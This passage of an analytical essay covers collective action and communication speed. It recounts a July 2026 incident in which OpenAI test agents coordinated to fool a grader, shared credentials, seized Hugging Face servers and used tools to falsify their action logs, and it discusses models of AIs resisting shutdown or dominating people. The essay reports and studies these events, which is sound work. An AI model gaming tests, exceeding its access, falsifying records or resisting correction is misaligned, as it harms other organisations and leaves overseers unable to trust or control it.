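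Phones increased protest, but only when the economy was doing badly, presumably because people had less to protest about in good times. *Liberation Technology*, the economists' own summary in Microeconomic Insights, reports that when economic growth falls by about four percentage points, protests per person rise by 8 to 23 per cent more in an area with full phone coverage than in one with none. The effect was stronger in countries that were not democracies and where the state controlled the traditional media. About half of the effect came from better information and half from better coordination.

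A protest is only an attempt at resistance, and the study does not show how many protests succeeded. People can also use phones to organise attacks. Danning cites three studies that linked better phone coverage in Africa to more violent collective action. The evidence therefore supports the narrower conclusion that phones help people act together when they already have a reason to.

Under the illustrative rule, the effect of a faster channel depends on who can use it. Suppose that 10 out of 100 equally strong people are plotting to dominate the rest, and that a sixth of the other 90 would resist in time. The 10 plotters would face 15 resisters and fail. A radio station that only the plotters can use might double their number to 20. If a sixth of the remaining 80 still resisted, the plotters would face only about 13 people and succeed. If a phone network doubled both the number of plotters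 and the share of others who resist, 20 plotters would face about 27 resisters and fail.

A government can try to keep fast communication for itself. On 28 January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt shut down mobile phone service and most of the internet. The crowds grew anyway, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned two weeks later. When the shutdown began, many Egyptians already knew that others were in the streets and where to find them.

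### Exploring and copying

People solving a problem can explore new answers or copy the best one they have seen. Copying usually brings results sooner, but if everybody copies, nobody finds anything better. Fast communication makes copying easier, so it could leave a group stuck with a mediocre answer.

In an invented example of this, farmers choose between millet and rice, and between dry and irrigated fields. The table gives the harvest from each combination.

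| | Dry field | Irrigated field |
|---|---|---|
| Millet | 5 | 4 |
| Rice | 3 | 8 |

A farmer grows millet on dry land and gets 5. Irrigating the millet or switching to rice without irrigation would each leave her worse off, so if she changes one thing at a time, she stays with what she has. Her neighbour has irrigated her millet and gets 4, but would get 8 if she switched to rice. If the neighbour hears about the 5 before she tries rice, she may copy the first farmer and never find out. She has more time to try rice in a valley where news travels slowly.

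David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated a larger version of this problem in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). Each of 100 agents had to make 20 yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depended on five others. In every round, if any of the agents it was connected to had a better solution, an agent copied the best one. Otherwise it changed one of its own choices at random and kept the change if it helped.

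When every agent could see all the others, the group improved quickly but soon settled on one solution and stopped improving. When the agents formed a chain and saw only their nearest neighbours, good solutions spread slowly and the group did worse at first. But several different solutions survived long enough to be improved, and the chain eventually did better than the fully connected group.

In *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts got the opposite result with human players. They ran 256 online games in which groups of 16 looked for oil on a hidden map with one high peak and many lower ones. In each of 15 rounds, a player picked a spot, learned how much oil it held, and saw the spots and scores of three other players. The researchers connected the players in eight different ways, so that news of a good spot reached the whole group sooner in some games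 than others. Groups in which news travelled faster did better, even though Mason and Watts had chosen a map that should have favoured slower ones.

One possible reason is that people do not behave like Lazer and Friedman's agents. The agents always copied a better solution when they saw one, but a player who saw a good spot could keep exploring elsewhere. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* found in simulations that slow networks do better when everyone copies the most successful person they can see, while fast networks do better when people copy what most of their contacts are doing.

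A later experiment fits this explanation. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 competitions in which data scientists worked on hard statistical problems. The data scientists adopted a new solution only if it was better than their own, which is close to the rule the simulated agents followed. The groups with slower networks consistently found better solutions.

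The oil game differed in other ways. With only 15 rounds, it may have ended before a slow network could catch up. Every player had exactly three contacts, so even the fastest of the eight networks was far from letting everyone see everything. A player who copied a good spot on the map could find a better one by trying the places around it, whereas a farmer who copies millet on dry land gets no closer to anything better. The published results do not show how much each of these differences mattered.

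### Working apart and then comparing

Some problems can be solved only by combining ideas that different people have developed separately. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd tested this in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups* (2016). Groups of six developed virtual medicines by mixing ingredients. They could develop medicines along two separate lines, and the best medicines needed products from both.

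In some groups, all six people could see each other's work throughout. Other groups split into three pairs that swapped members twice, as *Collective minds* describes. Members of the fully connected groups copied whoever was doing best, so they tended to pursue the same line of development. The pairs kept both lines going, and members who moved brought their discoveries with them. Some of these partly connected groups made complex medicines that no fully connected group produced.

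Too little contact is also a problem, because people who never meet cannot combine what they know. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports that an intermediate amount of contact can work best, and compares the experiments with the way foragers live. The BaYaka, foragers in central Africa, live in separate camps and sometimes visit each other. One study listed 32 medicinal plants that they use, and nobody knew all of them.

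In *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence* (2018), Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer asked people in groups of three to each find the shortest route through a set of cities. Members of some groups saw one another's routes after every round, some after every third round, and some never. People who never saw the others' routes found the best possible route more often than those who saw them every round, but their average score was worse. Groups that shared routes every third round did well on both measures.

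The breaks seem to have worked because people had time to try something different before they saw what others had done. Similarly, the simulated groups in *Copy or collaborate?* did well when members first worked together on new solutions and only later began to copy the best one. When groups worked this way, the fully connected ones beat the chains, so the harm comes from copying too early rather than from having many contacts.

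### Which delays help, and whom

Delay helps a group solve a problem when members use the time to explore separately and can compare their results afterwards. The benefit comes late, and until then people may have to make do with worse solutions. Doctors facing a new disease need the best treatment known this week, so they should share results at once, while laboratories looking for a cure over ten years have time to try different approaches. People get some of this delay without planning it, because they need time to read and think, but AI agents that trade messages in seconds may need someone to build it in.

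Whether delaying messages protects people from domination depends on whose messages are delayed. Cutting the telephone lines at Gwangju slowed the army's opponents, whereas jamming RTLM would have slowed the killers. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda, asked other countries to jam the station, but American officials decided against it. The Defense Department put the cost at about $4 million, and opponents said that jamming would violate Rwanda's sovereignty and the freedom of the press. Yanagizawa-Drott argues that leaving the station on the air led to many deaths, though he notes that his calculation ignores how the extremists might have replaced it. They would still have had the army's communications and the local officials who did most of the recruiting. But the Tutsi would have lost nothing, because they had never been able to use the station for their own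 messages.

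## AI agents that joined forces in July 2026

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on a computer or in the world to complete a task. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI found a way to message each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them went on to attack another company. Most of the agents were copies of one model, so they were similarly capable, and all of them could use a fast communication channel.

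The most detailed account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove confidential details. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers a longer period, though it comes from the company whose safeguards failed.

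### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

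Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But some had read a paper about ExploitGym, and they believed a grader would check how each agent had obtained its flag, so hundreds of agents set out to fool the grader. Some looked for clues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, hoping to find records of earlier attempts.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
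|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a first note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage; OpenAI rebuilds the affected service, which also wipes the board, and resumes testing |
| 8 July | An agent starts a new board |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials and shares them |
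| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack and gain control of some Hugging Face servers |
| 12 July | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the rest |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, which have by now gained control of some of its own research computers |
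| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack and says so publicly |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company detected the break-in earlier that week, largely with its own AI. OpenAI had software to monitor agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, but this estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI improved the software after studying the incident.

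OpenAI's staff also communicated more slowly than its agents. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board that another team had seen in late May. On 11 July, one agent's attack method reached hundreds of other agents within hours.

### Why they joined, and which ones refused

METR inferred the agents' motives from the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. It had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with more than one label allowed per agent. Access to the grader or information about it was a reason for 97 agents, and solutions or records of earlier attempts were a reason for 89. METR concluded that the main motive was to understand the grader rather than to steal answers, but it had no time to check the labels closely. OpenAI's account gives more weight to the search for solutions.

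On either reading, the agents were trying to pass a test. But 66 of the 100 also showed a broader interest in credentials or computers that the whole group could use. They sought power over other people's systems because it might be useful, even when they had no clear use in mind.

The agents were also unusually willing to help each other. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn about the grader. Coordinators recruited agents that had little computing budget left, and sometimes pressed them to keep their promises. METR noticed no agents leaving the hard work to others, a problem that has often caused alliances of states to fail. The agents also mostly trusted strangers immediately, whereas Madison expected plotters to grow more distrustful as their number increased.

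Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it. Many had noted that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR describes one agent that decided the activity was malicious and stayed out entirely, and OpenAI quotes others that "walked away". Some agents objected only to particular steps. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the others for consent, another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first dropped it.

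No agent alerted a person. METR searched about 1,300 records of the agents' work and found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so.

Refusal worked in Seoul because President Yoon needed particular units to reach the chamber before the vote. The attack on Hugging Face did not depend on any particular agent, so when one declined, hundreds of others could do its work. The veto succeeded only because the agent that wanted to send the email had asked first. Still, the refusals show that copies of one model do not always make the same decision, since each copy has seen different messages and done different work.

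### An assigned test and ordinary ability

The agents did not greatly exceed human ability. OpenAI describes the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it already sold to the public. The agents discovered several unreported software flaws, but they wasted days on wrong theories and overwrote each other's work. The defenders, who had AI of their own, could still counter them, and Hugging Face ended the agents' access by cancelling credentials.

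OpenAI had also told these agents to hack something, and had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' models run with. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Impossible tasks also mattered, as 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often agents doing office work would behave this way, or of whether AI systems would side with each other against people.

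But people can lose control of AI systems that are not superintelligent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. OpenAI's goals were to keep its agents apart and measure what each could do alone, and for several days it failed at both without knowing it.

### How fast 1,200 agents can talk

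A group of 1,200 agents has 719,400 possible pairs (1,200 × 1,199 ÷ 2). If agents could only talk in private, they would need that many channels for everyone to reach everyone else. With a shared board, each agent needs only one connection to post messages that all the others can read.

People can use a notice board too, but they cannot read it as fast as AI agents can. In 2019 the linguist Christophe Coupé and three colleagues compared 17 languages and found that speech carries about 39 bits of information a second, with little difference between languages. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

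Suppose each of the 1,200 writes a 75-word message, which carries about 780 bits. An AI model reads or writes such a message as about 100 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The AI speeds below are round assumptions of 100 tokens a second for writing and 5,000 for reading.

| | Person speaking or listening | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Produce one message | 20 seconds | 1 second |
| Take in all 1,200 messages | 6 hours 40 minutes | 24 seconds |

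Unlike a person, who could follow only a few of the others in such a group, an agent could keep up with everyone. But the agents wrote much less than they could have, presumably because they spent most of their time on their tasks. In the first three hours, each one posted about once every eight minutes on average. The board also became crowded, so one agent created a personal mailbox to avoid searching a huge list, and other agents later copied the idea.

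The agents worked fast, which left them less time to restrain each other. One announced a risky step and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it. It waited only about 40 seconds, got no answer, and went ahead.

It also makes the agents hard for people to check. METR received about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to read one record of three million tokens. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which OpenAI eventually allowed to process up to 400 million tokens a minute.

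The investigators' agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that Sol had misled the investigators on purpose.

### Copying a skill

An agent that found a working method could post the program itself, whereas people who have a difficult skill explained to them still have to practise it. METR identified nearly 6,000 files on the board, some of which held tools that let an agent falsify parts of the record of its own actions. An agent first shared such a tool widely on 9 July, and at least 30 agents had used one by the end of that day. METR eventually found signs of such use in at least 96 records. The falsifications METR saw were small tests.

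What the agents discovered also outlasted them. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget, and the new agent later directed hundreds of others. Skills also spread between models. Sol agents reproduced one of the attacks on Hugging Face that the other model had carried out first.

Training allows a more complete kind of copying because it stores what a model has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine its responses. Anyone who has the weights can run as many copies as they have computers for, and each copy starts with all of the original's skills. Training ten more radiologists takes years, but if one AI model learned to read scans as well as a radiologist, its owner could run ten copies the same afternoon. Teaching the skill to a different model takes more work, such as training it on the first model's answers, but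 can still be much quicker than teaching a person.

Copying therefore weakens the restraint that comes from differences in capability. A group of AI agents that lacked a skill would need to find or train only one agent that had it, and could then copy that agent instead of relying on outside specialists.

### Different models, same mistakes

Copies also share faults. The agents believed that ExploitGym checked how they had obtained their flags. This was reasonable, because the published version does, but OpenAI's version did not. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out in the first few hours. Instead, they exchanged tens of thousands of messages over several days and mostly kept trying to get around the nonexistent check.

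A mixed group might correct such errors if its members made different ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do, using two large sets of multiple-choice answers. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
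|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company were more alike, but so were more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are tempting and would fool many people too. The finding about accuracy is harder to explain away, and it suggests that models may become more alike as they improve.

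Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much independent judgement a group of models provides. If *k* models make errors with an average correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent votes. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, and their errors had a correlation of 0.39. The nine were therefore worth 9 ÷ 4.1, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models like these could never raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. For human judges on three such tasks, Kohli gives figures between 4.0 and 5.8.

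In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At 0.68, ten copies were only as useful as 1.4 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a much higher correlation between different models, 0.74 to 0.82 for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, though some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

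This formula applies to judgements, but the agents in July gained a great deal from having many copies in other ways. For example, a thousand copies can try a thousand different passwords even if they all misunderstand the grader.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect when one model has to check another. The danger is that both accept the same false claim, because then nobody looks further. If each accepts a share *p* of false claims, both accept

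*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

If two checkers each accept 20 per cent of false claims (*p*) and their errors have a correlation of 0.36 (*r*), both accept 9.8 per cent of false claims. Lowering *r* to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent, while lowering *p* to 15 per cent instead reduces it to 6.8 per cent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used one method of reading the internal activity of 15 models and found correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. Shared acceptance of false claims was 9.8 per cent within families and only fell to 8.9 per cent across them. With another method, it rose slightly.

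Other results are more encouraging. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 52 models on 130 graduate-level science questions and found that at least one model answered each question correctly, although somebody would still have to know which model to believe. In a set of mathematics problems, about 5 per cent received no correct answer from any of the 17 models tested.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better sign that models err independently than their having different makers. They measured how differently 38 models put text together by using ordinary compression software, which can store two models' answers in less space together than apart if the answers share many patterns. Pairs with less in common gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten tests, even after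 allowing for tempting wrong answers and the models' accuracy. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

All these studies measured mistakes on questions, and two models that get the same questions wrong might still differ in whether they would join an attack. But a government that buys AI from several suppliers so that one system can catch another's faults should test whether the systems fail on the same cases before relying on them.

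## Law and bargaining between humans and stronger AI systems

A government that uses one AI system to catch another's faults still expects both to follow its orders. If AI systems became strong enough to ignore orders, people would need another way to live with them. Several writers have suggested trade, a law that binds both sides, or rivalry among the AIs. These proposals require only that AIs would lose more than they gained by attacking or robbing people, whether or not they cared about them.

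### Contracts instead of a first strike

Under current law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it, which may retrain or delete it at will. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this could lead to war. Suppose an AI's goals overlap only partly with its owner's. The owner would prefer a replacement whose goals overlap more, so it has a reason to shut the AI down. The AI cannot pursue its goals once it is off, so it has a reason to resist. Because police and soldiers would side with the owner, the AI has a reason to disable them too.

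Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, describe this as a game between humans and AIs. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other for good.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AIs hold back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Humans therefore do better by attacking, whatever the AIs do, and the same is true of the AIs. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back. A treaty would not help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it.

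Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them. Companies already have these rights. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time and use that time for its own goals. Courts can enforce a deal of this size. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but trading can go on indefinitely, whereas an attack ends it. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

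They think simply forbidding people to switch AIs off would work less well. The ban would burden humans and give them nothing in return, so AIs would not expect humans to honour it for long. Threats would not deter an AI that already expects to be deleted, because it has nothing more to lose. But if the AI owned property, a court could fine it for breaking the law.

The figure of 1,667 trades assumes that trade never breaks down. Suppose instead that each trade has a one in 1,000 chance of being the last, perhaps because a new government cancels the AIs' rights. The two sides can then expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000, so attacking is better. Salib and Goldstein suggest that if the two sides gave less weight to the future, they would generally just need more trades. But if the chance of a breakdown exceeds 0.06 per cent per trade, no number of trades is enough. The payoffs are invented,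 but whatever they are, the gains from trade must be large or last a long time to outweigh the gain from attacking.

Peace also requires trust, because attacking remains the best reply to an attack. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total, an AI does better by trading as long as it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 50 per cent. If trade is worth 5,100, it has to think the chance is below about 9 per cent. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, while they can still easily refuse, as evidence that they mean to cooperate.

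They also cite research on trade and peace among people, such as the finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. This is encouraging, but neither community could have destroyed the other without serious harm to itself, so the finding is weak evidence about how a much stronger trading partner would act.

### What a stronger AI might still buy

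People can trade with AIs only while they have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think that human work might keep its value even if AIs did every job better, because of comparative advantage. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could use a robot to repair its servers better than any technician could. But if the repair used computing time worth $500 to the AI, and a technician charged $300, the AI would save $200 by hiring the technician.

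Whether an AI would keep human technicians alive to do repairs depends on which resource it is short of. Technicians don't use up computer chips, so an AI that is short of chips loses little by keeping them alive. But they do need energy, so an AI that is short of energy would rather do the repairs itself and take their share of the power supply. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's energy and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would invent something like fusion power, which would make chips the scarce resource again.

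They also make an exception for AIs that could reliably overpower humanity. Such an AI might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from attacking them, so legal rights would make no difference to its choice: "We are dead either way." Their plan is for AIs that have a fair chance of winning a war but would suffer heavy losses in it.

An AI might use its rights to grow rich, and then strong enough to fall under the exception. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AIs no right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their abilities secret, and would restrict their spending on weapons and political influence. They also suggest that humans keep some means of hurting a hostile AI, such as a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. This would give humans leverage, because losing those chips would hurt the AI more than it would hurt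 people. The system would have to be safe against false alarms.

Salib and Goldstein conclude that granting AIs rights is unlikely to increase the overall danger, because war is almost certain in their model without those rights. But that result depends on the payoffs they chose, and they acknowledge that other payoffs are plausible. If AIs would have left people alone anyway, letting AIs accumulate wealth would only add risk.

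### Why bargains fail

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some division of those things that both would prefer to fighting. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives three reasons why humans and AIs might still fail to agree on such a division.

One reason humans and AI systems might fight rather than make a deal is that they disagree about who would win. Suppose they are dividing 100 units and a war would destroy 20. If both think their chances are even, each expects 40 units from fighting, so both would prefer a deal that gives each side 50. But if each thinks it has a 65 per cent chance of winning, each expects 52 units from fighting, and no division of 100 can give both sides that much. Such disagreements are likely because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought a war of this kind.

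Bargaining could also fail if AI abilities grow quickly. An AI that expects to be twice as strong next year cannot credibly promise to keep to this year's terms, and humans who foresee this may prefer to fight now.

Humans and AIs may also lack obvious limits to agree on in a conflict. Two countries at war can agree to spare each other's cities, but an AI may have no cities or civilians, so it would gain nothing from the same rule.

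Goldstein and his article with Salib both deal with AIs of roughly human ability. He compares a much larger gap in ability to the one between people and the ants whose hills they step on, where the stronger side hardly notices what it loses in a conflict.

### Retiring among the robots

In a 2009 blog post quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country in which to retire. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they mostly want neighbours who are "law-abiding enough to respect our property rights". Hanson thought people could live comfortably on their investments if robots used the same law among themselves as they used with people.

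A British couple who retire to Spain may do no work there, but they rely on the same courts that protect the homes of millions of Spaniards. If the government let anyone seize the couple's flat, it would alarm its own citizens, unless it could assure them that only foreigners were at risk.

Governments have sometimes given that assurance. In 1972 Idi Amin ordered most of Uganda's Asian minority to leave within 90 days, and his government gave many of their businesses to its supporters. This badly hurt Ugandans, because Asians had run much of the country's trade. If AI systems seized the property of people their economy did not need, that economy would not suffer the same harm.

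In a related argument, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that even an AI that could defeat everybody would have to weigh war, which is wasteful and risky, against getting rich within a system of trade and law. Human weakness would make a war easier to win, he adds, but winning would bring little benefit because humans would be no threat. Barnett expects the laws of a world full of AIs to descend from present ones, which would let people keep much of their wealth even as they became relatively powerless.

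Weak people may own things that a stronger party wants. Africans were no threat to Europe in 1884, but they had land and rubber that Europeans wanted. Strong parties also sometimes break the laws they have lived under. In 88 BCE, the general Sulla's political opponents in Rome took a military command away from him, and he marched his army on the city to get it back. He had grown up and prospered under Roman law, but by then nobody in Rome could stop him.

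### Mohseni's model

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks whether a peaceful agreement with AI would leave people better off than they were before AI existed. This is a harder test than avoiding war, because bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if talks failed. A shopkeeper who pays a gang for protection may be better off than if he refused, but worse off than before the gang arrived.

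The model has one unit of resources. Humans get a share *x*, and the AI gets the rest. Human wellbeing is

1 − *e*^(−*sx*),

where *s* is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their wellbeing was about 0.632. The other quantities describe the AI and the cost of a breakdown.

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability (*κ*) | How much the AI achieves towards its own goal with each unit of resources |
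| Independence (*θ*) | The fraction of its full productivity that the AI keeps without human help, from 0 to 1 |
| Cost of conflict for humans (*δ*) | The fraction of their earlier wellbeing that humans lose if bargaining fails |
| Cost of conflict for the AI (*γ*) | The fraction of its full output that humans can destroy if bargaining fails |
| Alignment (*α*) | The weight the AI gives to human wellbeing, from 0 to 1, with the rest going to its own goal |

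Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive for humans, so *s* = 5. Humans then need only a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before. Suppose also that sustaining the human work the AI relies on takes no more than a fifth of the resources.

An AI with no alignment gives people resources only to get their help. If its independence is 0.6, it can produce 60 per cent of its full output alone, so it will give up at most 40 per cent of the resources to keep people working. Humans need 20 per cent, so a deal can leave both sides better off. If the AI's independence is 0.9, it will give up at most 10 per cent, and no deal can restore what humans had. Humans can get the 20 per cent they need only if independence is no higher than 0.8. Capability doesn't change this limit, because doubling it doubles what the AI can produce with and without human help.

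Even if the AI's independence is below 0.8, humans might get a poor deal. Suppose its independence is 0.5, keeping people at work takes only 5 per cent of the resources, and a breakdown would leave humans with half their earlier wellbeing. Humans would accept any share above about 7.6 per cent, and an AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer them little more. The agreement would be peaceful and voluntary, but people would be about half as well off as before.

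### How much an AI would have to care

A fully independent AI gains nothing from human help. If it also had no alignment, it would leave people as well off as before only if they could destroy more than a fifth of its output. Being able to destroy 30 units would be enough against an AI that produces 100 units, but not against one that produces 200, because 30 units would be only 15 per cent of its output. Humans would have to increase their destructive power as fast as the AI increased its output. Mohseni does not count such a peace as mutual cooperation, since the AI would be better off without people.

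If humans cannot do that much damage, everything depends on alignment. Mohseni proves a lower bound for a fully independent AI:

*α* ≥ *κx* / (*κx* + 0.632),

where *x* is now the share that humans need, 0.2 in this example. At capability 10, leaving them that share costs the AI 2 units of its own goal and gives humans 0.632 units of wellbeing. The AI will do this only if it values a unit of human wellbeing more than three times as much as a unit of its goal, which means an alignment above 0.76. The bound applies however the two sides bargain. The last column shows what they need if the AI has all the bargaining power.

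| Capability | Lower bound on alignment | Required if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

These numbers depend on the units used to measure human wellbeing and the AI's goal, so nobody could test a real system and find that it scored 0.97. The upward trend would appear in any fixed units.

Even an AI that passed this test would dominate people by Pettit's definition. Mohseni partly addresses this by letting humans value control (the ability to correct the AI) as well as wealth. He finds that the AI then needs some alignment to tolerate correction, and more if correction is more likely to succeed.

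### What the result assumes

Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it needs people less, bargains more effectively, can hurt them more in a conflict, and loses a smaller fraction of its output when they fight back. These assumptions are plausible, but the model does not prove them. For example, people might keep finding new kinds of work that AI needs, and AI would then stop becoming more independent of them.

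The result that alignment must become almost perfect also depends on the AI having insatiable goals, meaning that as its capability grows, extra resources become ever more valuable to it compared with their value to humans. An AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible could always use another data centre, while one that wants to run a single city's trains well would eventually have all the computing power it could use.

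Mohseni ran the model with 16,384 combinations of parameter values to see how much insatiable goals matter. In the combinations where the AI was highly independent, had strong bargaining power and could hurt people badly, the typical alignment required was 0.984 with insatiable goals and 0.511 without them. It therefore matters a great deal whether developers can build capable AIs that are satisfied with a limited amount.

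Growth might also mean that supporting people takes few resources. If human productivity rose as fast as AI capability, the figures in the last column of the table would level off at about 0.73. Mohseni replies that people will always need some land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far.

Another objection is that an AI that doesn't need people could leave them alone. Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing in that case, but he points out that an AI can harm people without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy.

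Mohseni argues that people benefit from comparative advantage only if their work is worth more to the AI than the resources they live on and they avoid undercutting each other. If a million technicians can do the same repair, the AI can hire whoever asks least, and wages fall to the minimum people would accept rather than have no deal. In one of his examples, the 5 per cent of the population who control the chip supply stay better off than before AI until the AI's independence passes 0.92, even if it does not care about anyone. When its independence is only 0.5, everyone else needs it to have an alignment of 0.81 to be better off, although this gap depends on his assumption that they bargain from a weaker position.

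Very unequal biological partners can live together for a long time, but the weaker one can be lost once the stronger has another way to get the same work done. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, descend from bacteria that were once independent. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do the essential work they still did. The number of horses and mules in the United States likewise fell sharply once farmers had tractors. People set the terms on which the remaining domestic animals live, and control their breeding.

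Mohseni replies to Hanson that somebody has to enforce the law. If the enforcer is an AI, people depend on that AI caring about them. If the law is a rule built into the AI, building it in is a kind of alignment. If AI remains an obedient tool, people depend on those who control it. This seems right for a law that humans can no longer help enforce. But Mohseni's model treats AI mostly as one party, whereas Hanson and Barnett imagine many AIs that need the law to protect them from each other.

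### Would rival AIs protect people?

Dan Hendrycks suggested in 2023 that AIs might jointly restrain a dangerous one, much as a forager band restrains a bully. Suppose ten AIs have equal strength and one triples its own. Any four of the others could still defeat it together. They would have a reason to try, since an AI that could dominate people might soon be able to dominate them too.

The coalition fails if too many of its members share the same fault. If six of the ten AIs are copies of one model and turn on the other four together, the six win. The remaining AIs also have less reason to act when the aggressor threatens only people. Europe's governments kept one another from ruling the continent while agreeing on rules for taking land in Africa. Rival AIs could similarly divide people's property among themselves.

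Competition between AIs for human help would help people more, but only while AIs need that help. In Mohseni's model, two AIs that both want human workers bid against each other until people receive the full value of their work. Competition doesn't increase that value, which at an independence of 0.9 is 10 per cent of the resources, half of what people need in the example.

The computer scientist Wei Dai argued in 2019 that AIs might not remain rivals, because they could coordinate far more easily than people can. Suppose one AI wants telescopes, another wants data centres, and each has a formula that scores every possible outcome. They could build a successor that scored outcomes by adding 60 per cent of the first formula to 40 per cent of the second, and give it all their resources. Once merged, they would have nothing to fight about and no need for laws to keep the peace between them.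 Hanson's retired humans would then lose their protection, which depended on AIs needing the same laws.

Barnett doubted that powerful AIs would have goals that could be written as a neat formula. Present systems acquire their goals in training, and nobody can extract a formula for them. Hanson added that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. But OpenAI's agents carried out a joint attack in July 2026 without merging.

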